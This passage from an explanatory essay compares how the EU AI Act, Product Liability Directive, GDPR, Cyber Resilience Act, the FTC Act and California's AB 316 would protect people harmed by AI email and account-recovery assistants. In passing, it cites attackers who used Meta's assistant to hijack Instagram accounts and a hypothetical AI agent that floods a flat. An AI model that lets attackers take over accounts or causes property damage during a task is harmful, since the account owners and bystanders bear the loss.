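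The larger difficulty is that most email assistants and recovery tools probably aren't high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Draft guidelines from May 2026 could extend the category to some general-purpose assistants, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. To avoid this, a provider would have to rule out high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer that contradicts the provider's other material wouldn't be enough, so an office assistant that its maker recommends for choosing between job applicants might count as high-risk.

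Lawmakers have also postponed these duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

Some other parts did start on that date. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules. Companies must now generally make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. That requirement would not have helped the owners of the hijacked Instagram accounts, because the people talking to Meta's assistant were the attackers.

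### Do strict rules delay useful features?

Companies and some politicians argue that rules like these keep useful features away from people. Meta launched its AI assistant in the US in September 2023 but in the EU only in March 2025, and blamed Europe's complex regulation for the delay. If a recovery tool arrives 18 months late, users locked out in the meantime have to wait for human support. A small company may also decide not to launch in Europe at all if it can't afford lawyers to study four sets of European rules, as a large company can.

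In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Parliament debated AI liability in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want new liability rules for AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

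Kokalari's point about the number of rules is fair, but the AI Act is a poor substitute for liability. It doesn't give victims a right to compensation, and its duties for high-risk systems are a year or more away and probably won't apply to most email assistants. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn directive and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contributed to a system.

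Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. The comparison works for an agent that floods a flat, but less well for stolen letters, because even the new product rules would require compensation for the burnt house and not for the letters.

Defenders of strict liability also answer that it can speed up the use of new technology. In the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, lawmakers express the hope that clear rules will encourage companies to offer AI products and people to use them, but this is a prediction, not evidence. The directive does protect innovation to some extent, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and a company can release an improved version without admitting that the old one was unsafe.

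The objection is most convincing against rules that require a lot of paperwork before launch, whatever the risk. Liability lets a company launch whenever it likes, as long as it pays for the damage. Some precautions would also cause little delay. Comparing two email addresses, for example, might take an engineer an afternoon, so it would not have made locked-out users wait 18 months.

### What each group gets

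| Rule | User enrolled by default | Reachable account holder | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Protection if she couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, but rarely money | The same, with a stronger case because he had no switch | Probably the same as an account holder |
| AB 316 | The company has one defence fewer | The same | The same |
| GDPR | Protective defaults, adequate security and compensation | The same | The same, if he learns of the leak |
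| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, not for leaks | The same | The same |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Safer settings from December 2027, if the product is covered | Safer design, if the tool is covered | Indirect protection through safer products |
| AI Act | Little, unless the assistant is high-risk | Little | Little |

Opting in weakens a user's position under the FTC Act, because she could have left the feature off. But the company still owes her adequate security under the GDPR, and she can still claim for a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

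The brother's options depend most on where he lives. In France, he could demand compensation from the email company. If he linked the stolen scan to a breach of its systems, the company would have to prove that its security was appropriate. In Oregon, he would probably have no negligence claim for the leak, and the FTC could order the company to improve its security without requiring it to pay him.
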